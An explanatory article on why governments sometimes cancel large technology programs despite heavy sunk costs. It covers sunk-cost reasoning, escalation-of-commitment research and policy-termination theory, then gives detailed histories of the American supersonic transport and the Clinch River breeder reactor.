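# Large technology programs cancelled despite heavy sunk investment

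## Why money already spent is expected to protect a program

Governments and voters have sometimes ended large technology programs after billions had been spent on them. The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee in 1983, and the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, was completed but never entered commercial service. Austrian voters rejected a finished nuclear plant in 1978, and Germany shut its last reactors in 2023. Several governments that chose to give up nuclear power have since changed course.

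These reversals are relevant to artificial intelligence, where companies have put very large sums into data centers, power supply and chips since about 2023. It is easy to assume that spending on this scale ensures the building will continue, as people once assumed about nuclear power. In 1981 an American nuclear executive told a reporter that "no one with any sense would abort a $2.5 billion construction project", and concluded that the industry should start building plants before its opponents noticed.

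In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), the psychologists Arkes and Blumer quoted that executive alongside two US senators defending the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project whose funding came up for review in the same year. Senator Denton said that ending a project with $1.1 billion in it would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Senator Sasser argued that it would be wasteful to stop so late, but not to finish the canal. Arkes and Blumer admit that both men may have had other reasons for wanting the canal, but the senators evidently thought this argument would persuade people.

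### What a sunk cost is

A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered. The cost to complete is the further money needed to finish. In standard economic reasoning, only the cost to complete and the future benefits should count in deciding whether to continue, because the sunk cost is the same whether the program continues or stops.

In an invented example, a government has spent $8 billion on a plant and needs another $4 billion to finish it. The finished plant would be worth $3 billion, counting everything it would yield minus its running costs.

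| Billions of dollars | Stop now | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent | −8 | −8 |
| Cost to complete | 0 | −4 |
| Value of the finished plant | 0 | +3 |
| Total | −8 | −9 |

Finishing leaves the government $1 billion worse off than stopping. The first row, the $8 billion already spent, is the same in both columns, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Finishing would still be $1 billion worse if the government had spent $80 billion so far, or nothing. It is therefore a mistake to argue that "we cannot throw away eight billion dollars", since that money is gone whether the government finishes or stops.

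Resale value and cancellation penalties do belong in the sum. If the government can sell half-built equipment for $0.5 billion, that part of the spending was never sunk, and stopping is the better choice by $1.5 billion. If instead contracts oblige it to pay $2 billion in cancellation penalties, finishing is better by $1 billion. Defenders of a program therefore have a good reason to sign contracts that are expensive to break.

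### When finishing is the right choice

A program that nobody should have started can become worth finishing. Suppose $10 billion of the same plant's $12 billion cost has already been spent, and the finished plant would still be worth $3 billion. Finishing it would cost another $2 billion, for a total loss of $9 billion, while stopping would lose $10 billion.

The sunk share makes this easier to see. It is the money spent divided by the money spent plus the cost to complete, at the moment of decision. Finishing pays when the value of the finished plant exceeds the cost to complete, and a little rearranging turns this into a threshold:

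sunk share > 1 − (value when finished ÷ total cost)

In the example, the threshold is 1 − 3/12, or 75%, so the government should stop if it has spent $8 billion (a sunk share of 67%) but continue if it has spent $10 billion (83%). A vote to keep funding a nearly finished project is therefore not enough to show that legislators reasoned badly. They may have considered only the remaining cost and found it small.

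This defense depends on an honest estimate of the remaining cost. If engineers find, after the first $8 billion is spent, that the plant needs another $10 billion rather than $4 billion, the sunk share falls from 67% to 44%, and the higher total cost raises the threshold to 83%. A troubled program can spend for years without getting closer to completion, and the people best placed to estimate the remaining cost usually work for the program.

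A finished plant is at the other extreme, with a cost to complete close to zero and a sunk share close to 100%, so the threshold rule nearly always favors using it. Anyone who closes such a plant must believe that running it would do more harm than good or cost more than it brings in, and neither depends on what the plant cost to build.

### Escalation of commitment

Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. Arkes and Blumer ran ten experiments on the underlying habit, most of them questionnaires for college students in Ohio and Oregon.

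The experiment closest to a government program asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into an aircraft invisible to radar. When the work was 90% complete, a competitor brought out a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10% of the money. A second group read that the company had spent nothing yet, and that an employee had proposed using the last $1 million of research funds on such an aircraft, even though a competitor already had the same better one. Only 10 of 60 were in favor. Students might have assumed that a $1 million aircraft would be shoddy, so the researchers also tried the second version with a price of $10 million. Again, 10 students were in favor and 50 were against.

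Past spending was also associated with more optimistic forecasts. Students who imagined they had already spent the money put the aircraft's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, against 34 for those who had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism caused the wish to continue or followed from it. Either way, the link matters for public programs, because the value of a finished project always has to be forecast, often by people already committed to it.

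In the one field experiment, the seller randomly charged 60 people buying season tickets at the Ohio University theater the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. The researchers excluded six people who were attending as couples, leaving 54. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while the discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five plays, the difference was gone. The statistical evidence is weak because the early difference only just passes a lenient one-sided test and the discount had no significant effect across the whole season.

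Another of the ten results is weaker than its fame suggests. Students imagined holding tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend, a $100 trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. More than half, 33 of 61, chose the $100 trip, apparently to avoid wasting the larger sum. But in a later version a radio station gave the trip away, so nobody had paid, and almost the same proportion, 44 of 86, still chose Michigan. Students could be treating a higher price as a sign of a better trip, in which case the question does not measure sunk cost. Arkes and Blumer also asked whether the effect is stronger when people have a personal stake, and they drew no firm conclusion. The ski trips showed no significant difference, but in the aircraft question 41 of 48 students who imagined running the company would finish the job, against 37 of 58 who read about a company run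 by others.

The aircraft result is much larger and harder to explain away, but it has its own flaw. The company that has spent the most is also the closest to finishing, and wanting to finish a job may be a separate motive from not wanting to waste money. Training did not seem to help. Students who had just covered sunk costs in an economics course chose the more expensive ski trip about as often as students who had never taken economics, roughly a third of the time in each group.

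Arkes and Blumer offered two explanations. One comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. People feel the first losses most sharply and each further loss less, so someone who has already lost a lot will risk a bit more for a chance to break even. People also especially dislike a certain loss, and cancellation makes the loss certain. The other explanation is that stopping amounts to admitting that the money was wasted, and people do not like to look wasteful. The wish to avoid looking wasteful can also discourage new spending. In a question about a printing company, 49 of 64 students said they would buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000 if the company had just bought delivery trucks, but only 43 of 81 would do so if it had just bought a press. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* (Zhu and Feldman, 2025) repeated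 three later studies by Arkes on the same motive. The original finding held up in two of the three scenarios, and in one of those two, participants rated minimizing waste as their most important reason.

The term escalation of commitment goes back to *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), which added personal responsibility as a further factor. Staw asked about 240 business students to act as the financial head of a declining company. Half of them chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million for development. The other half read that someone else had chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the favored division had either recovered or kept losing money, and split a further $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen the division themselves and seen it fail gave it the most, about $13 million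 on average. The other three groups gave the favored division between roughly $8 million and $9.5 million.

Later tests have found little support for this finding. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) found little sign of it among 365 subjects in seven comparisons involving advertising and product design. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the Economics and Business Review (2021), used Staw's own scenario in Polish with 365 participants, about 50% more than in the original study. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing well, and who had made the first choice made no measurable difference. However, the study left out a step in which Staw had asked the responsible students to justify their first decision in writing. If people escalate to defend themselves, that step may help produce the effect.

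Other attempts fall in between. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, rebuilt the experiment under the stricter protocols of experimental economics and found that people react differently to bad news when they made the investment themselves and when the news comes with a financial loss. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reported partial support for Staw. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants honored sunk costs in hypothetical scenarios but did the reverse in a task where they had to act.

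On balance, people asked about imaginary projects tend to favor one that has already had money spent on it. The more specific claim that the person who made the bad decision will cling to it hardest is much less well supported. Jerry Ross and Barry Staw later used this idea to interpret the history of Shoreham, but it is too uncertain to support a prediction about Congress.

Questionnaire studies of students also may not show how legislatures behave. Umphres (2020) suggests one possible link. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, observers rated decision makers who stuck with a prior investment as more competent, warmer and more confident than those who gave up. When there was no prior investment, the ratings reversed. If voters judge politicians in the same way, a politician who understands sunk costs can still gain by honoring them.

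Politicians do argue that a program should continue because of the money already spent on it. Pigeon (2021), in the opinion article *How Sunk Costs Keep Government Deficits Growing*, recalls that the US defense and veterans' departments spent four years and $1 billion on a joint health-record system that never worked. When the departments gave it up, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Jeff Miller, from opposite parties, both objected that so much money had already gone into it, but too late to save the system. Pigeon also counts the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of the sunk cost fallacy, because Congress backed away from cutting it in 2011 after researchers protested that cancellation would waste more than it saved. This example is less convincing because the telescope, launched six months after the article appeared, has been a scientific success, and the researchers may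 have been making a sound argument about the remaining cost and future benefit.

### How a program creates its own defenders

Past spending also protects a program in a way that doesn't depend on faulty reasoning. Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning that an existing policy changes later politics by creating groups that defend or oppose it. Paul Pierson did much to establish the idea in the 1990s, arguing that scholars should study policies as causes of politics as well as results of it. In *Limiting Policy Backlash*, Patashnik describes the usual mechanism, in which a policy builds a mass constituency and changes what interest groups, elected officials and bureaucrats want and can do.

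The constituency for a large technology program is easy to identify. Contractors have orders, workers have jobs, a town has a tax base, a member of Congress has a construction site in the district, and an agency has a budget line. Each loses something definite if the program ends, while the saving is spread thinly over all taxpayers. The program therefore becomes entrenched, or politically hard to end. Linda Cohen and Roger Noll examined this process in American federal technology programs.

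These groups mostly defend money they have yet to receive, since the cost to complete a program is future income for its contractors. Builders therefore have the most at stake when a great deal remains to be spent, although the economic case for finishing is strongest when little remains. As construction winds down, their stake shrinks, and the defense of the project passes to whoever will own, operate or use it. A program in its last year of construction may be cheap to finish yet have fewer active supporters than it had five years earlier.

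Feedback can also weaken a program. Jacobs and Weaver (2010) argue in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change* that scholars have focused too much on self-reinforcing feedback and that negative feedback is probably very common. They describe several ways a policy can undermine itself. It may impose unforeseen losses on groups already organized enough to fight back. Voters tend to resent a loss more than they value an equal gain, which gives ambitious politicians a reason to campaign on the losses. New alternatives may also appear, so that ending the policy no longer means having nothing in its place.

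As spending on a program rises, the money that gives a contractor work may also raise an electricity customer's bill or put a plant beside someone's house. Whether heavy spending strengthens the program therefore depends on who gains, who loses, and which of them can use a veto point, a stage at which one body can stop the program, such as a budget vote, a permit decision or a court case.

### Why programs last and why they end

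Peter deLeon, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, approached the question from the other end, by asking why governments so rarely close anything down. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, gave six reasons for the long lives of government organizations and policies. Later writers on termination usually list them like this:

- Intellectual reluctance. Officials do not like to think about ending something they set up, or to concede that it failed.
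- Institutional permanence. Governments design agencies and programs to outlast the people who run them.
- Dynamic conservatism. An organization under threat adapts, and may take on a new purpose when the old one loses support.
- Anti-termination coalitions. Staff inside the program join forces with beneficiaries outside it.
- Legal obstacles. Statutes, contracts and rights to a hearing slow down a closure or block it.
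- High start-up costs. Getting a termination under way takes political effort, and often money to compensate the losers.

The list does not include sunk cost as a separate reason. The first item overlaps with the psychology of escalation, and the fourth is the protective form of policy feedback. The last refers to the cost of starting a termination, not the cost of launching the program. As a remedy, DeLeon proposed giving agencies incentives to evaluate their own programs and end the deficient ones.

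In *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, DeLeon (1982) distinguished three rationales for ending a program: cost savings, inefficiency, and conflict with the political ideology of those in power. DeLeon judged ideology the most important but held that formal evaluation was becoming increasingly critical to termination. If that ranking is right, a program's costs and efficiency are a poor guide to whether it will survive. A change of government could put an efficient program at risk, while a wasteful one could survive as long as its supporters held office.

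The ranking is still more a hypothesis than a finding. APPAM's *An Exploration of Policy and Program Termination* (2014), a panel outline from an American public policy conference, noted more than three decades later that researchers had hardly tested it. Ideology is difficult to measure, terminations are few, and most of the research is conceptual or covers single cases.

The same outline defines termination as the intentional ending of a government function, policy or program. Intention distinguishes a reversal from a delay, which leaves the program alive, a reduction, which leaves part of it, and an expiry, which nobody chooses. A program counts as a reversal if a body with the power to stop it, such as a legislature, a state government or an electorate, deliberately did so after enough had been spent for defenders to argue that stopping would waste the money. The money need not have been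 public, since a private utility paid for Shoreham, and the plant may have been anything from a set of drawings to a working reactor. The case still counts if a later government undid the decision. These cases can show how reversals happened, but not how often heavy spending keeps a program going, because they exclude the programs that survived. One survivor was the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, which Congress kept funding and builders finished in 1984.

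## The American supersonic transport, 1963 to 1971

The American supersonic transport, or SST, would have carried about 300 passengers at 1,800 miles per hour. The federal government paid for most of its development, Boeing held the contract to build it, and two powerful senators from Boeing's home state of Washington protected its funding. Congress funded the program with little difficulty throughout the 1960s, but refused further funding in March 1971. By then the government had spent more than $800 million, and no American SST had flown.

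### Kennedy's conditions

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to jointly build a supersonic airliner, the Concorde. On June 4, 1963, Pan American World Airways disclosed that it had taken options on six Concordes, and the next day President Kennedy announced an American competitor. *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos 1976), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working paper, argues that without foreign competition the government might have hesitated for some time.

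Kennedy asked for an aircraft that weighed 350,000 pounds, flew 4,000 miles and cost about as much to operate as an ordinary jet. The government would pay 75% of the development cost, up to $750 million, and the manufacturers would pay the rest. Kennedy also said the program could be changed or ended if engineers failed to solve the technical problems, if the aircraft could not cover its costs, or if its sonic booms disturbed the public too much.

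Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found "no economic justification" for an SST program, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of the dispute and the scientists involved. Within two weeks, four manufacturers told the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), which ran the program, that they probably could not take part on Kennedy's terms. Officials had wanted the companies to pay a quarter of the cost, partly to test the industry's confidence in the aircraft. When the companies objected, the government cut their share to 10%.

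### A heavier aircraft with a louder boom

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion, called a sonic boom. They hear it along the whole supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide, not only where the aircraft passes the speed of sound. Engineers measure a boom by the brief jump in air pressure, in pounds per square foot. Kennedy's proposal set limits of 1.5 pounds while cruising and 2 pounds while accelerating. Its drafters thought the public would accept 1 pound and expected only scattered reaction at 1.5. They compared 2.5 pounds to close-range thunder or an explosion.

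A heavier aircraft makes a stronger boom, so meeting these limits depended on keeping the weight down. Boeing won the contract on the last day of 1966 with a wing that pivoted. The pilot would spread it for takeoff and landing, when the aircraft needs more lift, and sweep it back for supersonic flight. Lockheed had offered a simpler fixed wing. Boeing's pivots had to bear the whole weight of the aircraft, and the heavy bearings and strengthened structure left too little capacity for passengers. In October 1968 Boeing replaced the swing wing with a fixed one that, as Bugos points out, looked much like Lockheed's original proposal.

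The FAA could now choose a small aircraft with poor economics, a large one with a louder boom, or cancellation, and it chose the large aircraft. An unnamed official had already described the agency's priorities to the New York Times in 1966 as "all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom".

| | Kennedy's objective, 1963 | Boeing's fixed-wing design |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, in pounds | 350,000 | 750,000 |
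| Boom in cruising flight, in pounds per square foot | below 1.5 | 2 |
| Boom during acceleration, in pounds per square foot | below 2 | 3.5 |

The FAA had picked a General Electric engine over a quieter one from Pratt & Whitney. By 1971 the acoustics specialist Leo Beranek, who supported the aircraft, was estimating that a meaningful reduction in noise would raise its weight to nearly 800,000 pounds. The added weight would have almost equaled the payload of passengers and cargo, which was about 50,000 pounds according to Bell's history thesis, *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (1974).

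### The Oklahoma City test

In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance by having military jets fly supersonically over Oklahoma City for five months. The city's 300,000 residents heard 1,254 booms, about eight a day, at regular hours in daylight. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot, and the FAA gradually made them stronger. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with booms of that strength. By then the FAA had received more than 15,000 complaints and nearly 5,000 claims for damage such as broken glass and cracked plaster.

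Supporters could take the 73% as encouraging, but the other 27% amounted to about 80,000 people if the poll was representative. The test was also milder than regular airline service would have been, because residents knew when to expect the booms, had none at night, and heard weaker ones than Boeing's final design would have made.

Damage from sonic booms was fairly cheap to compensate. Bell gives an estimate, based on several boom tests, of $400 to $700 for each supersonic pass over a city of a million people, a small sum compared with the fares of 300 passengers. The annoyance was a bigger problem. General Jewell Maxwell, who directed the program, predicted in 1968 that people would come to accept the boom as they had accepted the side effects of earlier advances in transport. The FAA continued to assume supersonic flight over land in many of its market forecasts.

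### Two reviews and a decision to continue

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 and ordered two reviews. One was by a committee of senior officials from several departments, whose working panels reported mostly discouraging findings. The environment panel concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic boom intolerable. The economics panel doubted that the SST could compete with ordinary jets, and the trade panel thought the Concorde's prospects were very much in doubt. When the committee's chairman, James Beggs, summarized this work, two members, including Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, protested in writing that the summary was too favorable.

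The other review came from outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin. They recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support for the prototypes.

Nixon announced in September 1969 that the program would continue so that the United States would keep leading the world in air transport. The secretary of transportation promised that the SST would not fly supersonically over the country. By then, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, all three of Kennedy's grounds for ending the program had been met. The technical ground is arguable. Boeing could perhaps have built the large aircraft, but it had not found a way to build the small, quiet and economical one that Kennedy described.

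The White House tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin got the committee's papers published that autumn, but an aide to Nixon refused to release the Garwin report, even when Reuss and six colleagues invoked a law that entitled them to it. The administration released it under pressure from a lawsuit in August 1971, five months after Congress had ended the program. When Interior Secretary Walter Hickel wrote to Nixon with doubts about the aircraft's finances and its effect on trade, the White House returned the letter with those paragraphs marked for deletion, and Hickel removed them.

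The secrecy was only partly effective. DuBridge mentioned the Garwin report in public, and congressional committees then invited Garwin to testify. Garwin told them that whenever Boeing failed to meet a specification, the FAA issued a new one for a less desirable aircraft. In the most widely quoted part of his testimony, he said that one SST would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off at once.

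Garwin's comparison was correct as a statement about sound energy. The SST's expected level was 125 decibels, on a scale adjusted for how people perceive noise, and the limit for the jumbo jets was 108. Each 10-decibel increase means ten times the energy, so the 17-decibel gap meant a factor of 10^1.7, or about 50. But people hear a 10-decibel increase as roughly a doubling of loudness, so the SST would have sounded louder by a factor of about 2^1.7, or a little over three. Karl Kryter, who devised the scale, thought the comparison was overkill but that the real increase was still beyond acceptable limits.

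### From Lundberg to a national coalition

Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle* divides the opposition into three phases. Until 1966 the opposition depended largely on Bo Lundberg, the head of Sweden's aeronautical research institute, who worked out many of the technical arguments that later opponents used.

The second phase began when William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, read one of Lundberg's articles. In March 1967 Shurcliff and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran it from home in the evenings and at weekends, and addressed newsletters to about 4,000 members with a machine built from wood, rubber bands and a bicycle handlebar grip. The league sent press releases and maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes to about 200 newspapers. Shurcliff's handbook on the SST sold more than 100,000 copies, and the league bought another 10,000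 at 16 cents each to mail to members of Congress, airline officials and others.

The league's money also helped pay for the third phase. In 1970 Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked on transportation as a White House fellow, brought environmental and other groups together in the Coalition Against the SST. Senate aides helped the coalition persuade more than a dozen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements against the aircraft. When the Department of Transportation sent members of Congress a map of the subcontracts their states could expect, the coalition responded with a map by the economist George Eads showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received.

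Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who had opposed the program since 1963, gave its critics a public platform. At Proxmire's hearings in May 1970, Russell Train, chairman of Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, testified that 500 supersonic airliners could over several years raise the water content of the stratosphere by 50% to 100%. He warned that this might warm the earth's surface and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light.

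The planes' effect on the atmosphere was much less certain than their sonic boom. In March 1971 the physicist James McDonald told a House committee that a large fleet could cause 10,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. William Kellogg, an atmospheric scientist who supported the program, replied that the expected ozone loss was about the same as the drop a person experiences by moving from Washington, D.C., to Boulder, Colorado. Nobody could settle the question before the votes, so members of Congress had to decide which side should bear the burden of proof. Later research on ozone loss gave more weight to nitrogen oxides in the exhaust and less to water vapor.

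### The case for building it

Magruder (1971), who directed the program in its last year, put the supporters' case to an Air Force Association audience in New York a month before the final votes. He argued that one SST, flying nearly three times as fast as existing jets, could do the work of two Boeing 747s or four and a half of the older 707s. Airlines needed aircraft that earned more per unit, he said, because wages were rising and they could not return to profit by cutting costs. He also rejected the idea that the country had to choose between aviation and human needs, because productive industries paid the taxes that funded social programs.

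By Magruder's figures, 50,000 to 60,000 engineers were already out of work on the West Coast, and one in five workers in Seattle was unemployed. The program's supporters feared the country would lose a skilled workforce it could not easily rebuild. George Meany, the head of the AFL-CIO labor federation, was the first witness for the program at Senate hearings in March 1971, and unions and manufacturers promised work for 150,000 people in an advertisement.

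Supporters argued for the SST on grounds of both trade and prestige. American companies had built 84% of the airliners in the non-communist world. Magruder's office estimated that their market share would fall by 15 percentage points if the Concorde and a family of other European aircraft succeeded. Treasury Secretary John Connally estimated that an American SST would benefit foreign trade by up to $22 billion over 20 years. The government would recover its investment through royalties once Boeing had sold 300 aircraft, and 26 airlines had already reserved 122. Supporters also had a precedent for a better aircraft succeeding despite a late start. The Boeing 707 won the market even though Britain's Comet, the first jet airliner, had entered service six years earlier.

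Supporters also answered environmental objections, arguing that two prototypes could not harm the stratosphere and that test flights might settle questions scientists could not settle on paper. Some senators thought that if other countries were going to build supersonic airliners anyway, an American model would at least come from a country that cared about pollution.

This case was persuasive to anyone who believed that supersonic travel was inevitable and would make money, but many of its numbers depended on sales far in the future. The economist Wassily Leontief expected fewer than 3,000 new jobs in the near term and thought it would take 10 to 15 years to create 200,000. Airlines had put down as little as $100,000 to reserve each aircraft, though the price might reach $60 million. The productivity claim was based on speed multiplied by seats, which left out time on the ground and the SST's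 fuel use per seat, about twice that of a 747.

The trade estimates counted aircraft sales but left out the money that additional American travelers would spend abroad. Nixon's review panel had included that spending in 1969 and found that the SST would probably harm the balance of payments. Paul Volcker, then a senior Treasury official, took the same view in May 1970 but said that a successful foreign SST would change the answer.

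Another weakness in the argument for building only the prototypes was that Congress could not count on royalties from hundreds of sales while remaining free to stop after the test flights. Two aircraft flying for 100 hours would also give scientists little evidence of what a fleet of 500 would do to the stratosphere.

### The votes

The program needed a new appropriation from Congress each year. The president could not spend money that Congress had not granted, so Congress could end the program by refusing to fund it. For years the program's supporters controlled these votes. Washington's senators, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, chaired committees that handled other senators' projects. When Proxmire won only 19 votes against the program in 1967, Magnuson boasted to a reporter that its supporters could have had half of those too if they had needed them.

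| Date | Chamber | For the SST | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1966 | Senate | 58 | 31 |
| October 1967 | Senate | 54 | 19 |
| December 1969 | Senate | 58 | 22 |
| May 27, 1970 | House | 176 | 162 |
| December 3, 1970 | Senate | 41 | 52 |
| December 8, 1970 | House | 213 | 174 |
| December 16, 1970 | House | 205 | 185 |
| March 18, 1971 | House | 203 | 217 |
| March 24, 1971 | Senate | 46 | 51 |
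| May 19, 1971 | Senate | 37 | 58 |

Support fell sharply in 1970, when the administration asked for $290 million to bring the prototypes close to flight. The Vietnam War was straining the budget, the economy was weak, and millions of people had just taken part in the first Earth Day. Challengers in that year's elections made the SST an issue in many states. An aide to Magnuson later said that trading votes and pressuring colleagues works on small matters but not when the whole country is watching.

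On December 3, 1970, the Senate deleted the entire $290 million. The House refused to do the same, and negotiators from the two chambers settled on $210 million. Senate opponents then filibustered the whole transportation budget until the leaders agreed to fund the SST only to the end of March and hold a separate vote on it. With a separate vote, members could no longer support the aircraft simply by passing a large transportation bill.

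In 1970, House supporters of the supersonic transport (SST) avoided a direct recorded vote on its funding by using a motion to cut off debate. From 1971, the House could record how each member voted on amendments. Bell considers this change significant because members could no longer back the SST quietly while claiming to oppose it. On March 18, 1971, the House voted to end the funding.

Nixon lobbied hard before the Senate vote six days later. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that he sent Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, who was wavering, a "Dear Margaret" letter canceling an order to close a naval shipyard on the state's border. Smith showed the letter to reporters and voted against the aircraft. Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, a close friend of Jackson's, also voted against it. He had supported the SST before, but his mail had been heavily against it. Nixon lost 17 Republicans,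 more than a third of the party's senators.

Supporters tried once more in May. The House voted to continue the work with $85 million that the administration had requested to close down the program. The Senate refused by 58 votes to 37, then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in the SST, as The Press reported in *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). A document from the GAO, the audit office of Congress, records that a House committee had wanted to do something similar in the 1968 budget by spending the program's termination reserve on development, because the government would have to pay any termination costs anyway.

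### Money spent and money still needed

Senator Milton Young of North Dakota argued in March 1971 that it would be a waste to stop the program when the government had already spent more than $800 million, two-thirds of the federal money planned for the prototypes. That implies finishing them would take about another $400 million. Representative William Whitehurst of Virginia put the share already spent at four-fifths.

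But the $400 million would have bought only two test aircraft, which airlines could not have put into service. Garwin's panel had estimated that getting from the prototypes to production could take another $3 billion to $5 billion. With that included, the money already spent was only about 13% to 19% of the total cost. The program therefore looked nearly complete only when measured against the prototypes, and the White House was still withholding the report that contained the larger estimate.

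In testimony to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the economist Paul Samuelson answered the argument that past spending justified continuing the program. He said that if the $800 million already lost was a good reason to continue, the reason would be much stronger after $1.8 billion had been lost.

In 1974, Bell wrote to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress to ask why they had voted as they did. Several who had switched from opposing the SST to supporting it could not bear to see the investment wasted, while others who had switched the opposite way did not want to waste more money. Many members never replied, and memories had faded, but the letters suggest that heavy spending led some members to support the SST and others to oppose it.

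In the letters, most of the consistent opponents named the environment as a main reason, while members who had turned against the aircraft more often gave its cost or other priorities. Bell concludes that neither objection alone would have been enough to stop the program. Suisman considers the sonic boom decisive. The two accounts are compatible, because the boom also damaged the economics. Once the administration had promised to keep supersonic flights away from American cities, the aircraft lost many of the routes on which the FAA had based its sales forecasts. Senator Hugh Scott of Pennsylvania similarly told Bell that concessions to environmental complaints had made the economics worse.

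### After the cancellation

The cancellation led to 7,500 layoffs, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State. Boeing's Seattle workforce had already fallen from 101,000 in 1968 to 55,000 at the end of 1970, mainly because airlines had stopped buying ordinary jets, and only about 4,800 of the remaining jobs depended on the SST. Nixon, who by then had made the breeder reactor the next major technology program, still insisted in September 1971 that the country should have built the aircraft.

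Britain and France finished the Concorde, although a 1971 editorial in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, had predicted that the American vote would encourage its opponents in Europe. Mary Goldring, the business editor of The Economist, told Congress in 1970 that Britain would have left years earlier if the decision had depended on cost, but stayed because of its treaty with France, the loss of face and the 60,000 jobs at stake. According to *The Other SSTs* in Invention & Technology, the manufacturers built only 20 aircraft, the two national airlines took seven each at far below the list price, and the program needed massive subsidies. The American SST would have been larger and faster, so the Concorde's failure does not prove that the American aircraft would have failed too. But it would have faced the same resistance to sonic booms over land and used far more fuel than ordinary jets.

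The FAA proposed a ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States in April 1970 and made the rule final after the program ended. The ban meant that the Concorde could fly at supersonic speed only over the ocean on its American routes, and it was still in force when the aircraft retired in 2003. In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and replace it with a noise standard that would let sufficiently quiet aircraft fly at supersonic speed over land. The ban would remain in force until the FAA rewrote its regulation.

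## The Clinch River breeder reactor, 1970 to 1983

The Clinch River breeder reactor was a 350-megawatt demonstration plant that the federal government planned to build in eastern Tennessee. Congress authorized it in 1970. President Nixon asked for construction money in June 1971, soon after Congress stopped funding the supersonic transport. President Carter later tried to end the project and failed, but in October 1983 the Senate refused to keep funding it. By then it had cost nearly $1.7 billion, and workers were still preparing the site.

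Henry Sokolski, who helped end the Clinch River project, wrote an account of it, *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (2019). He worked first at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and then for Senator Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire, a Republican who led the opposition to the reactor with Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat. His account gets the outline right, but some of its details do not match the congressional records.

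### A reactor that makes its own fuel

Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. A breeder has a blanket of uranium-238 around its core, and fast neutrons from the core turn some of the blanket into plutonium-239, which can sustain one. One plant then extracts the plutonium chemically from the used fuel, and another makes it into new fuel. A breeder can produce more fuel than it burns. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted the technology, illustrated this with a riddle about a boy named Johnny who burned three truckloads of plutonium to power New York for a year and had four left.

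Breeders were more expensive to build than ordinary reactors because plutonium is toxic and hard to handle, and the liquid sodium that cools the core reacts violently with water. They could pay for themselves only by saving on fuel. Fuel was a small part of a nuclear plant's lifetime cost, so uranium would have to become very expensive before the savings covered the extra building cost.

In the 1960s a uranium shortage seemed likely. The Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, which would have required more than a thousand large reactors. By 1982 the Commerce Department expected 105 gigawatts, according to Sokolski's Heritage Foundation paper *Clinch River* (1982). Prospectors had found new deposits in Australia and Canada, and Bumpers told the Senate that the price of uranium had fallen by more than half. The economist Linda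 Cohen said in a Los Angeles Times interview with Anne Michaud that the rationale for the plant had failed in 1975. The government kept trying to build it until 1983.

### Ten times the price

The electric utilities pledged $257 million toward the reactor, more than half of its first estimated cost. Later estimates appear in the Congressional Record (1983) and in the Congressional Budget Office's *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Financing Plans for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983).

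| Date of estimate | Total cost, in billions of dollars | Utilities' pledge as a share |
|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | 0.4 | 64% |
| 1972 | 0.7 | 37% |
| 1974 | 1.7 | 15% |
| April 1977 | 2.2 | 12% |
| December 1980 | 3.2 | 8% |
| 1983 | 4.1 | 6% |

Interest would have raised the utilities' payment to about $340 million, only 8% of the last cost estimate. The government had agreed to cover the rest, including any overruns.

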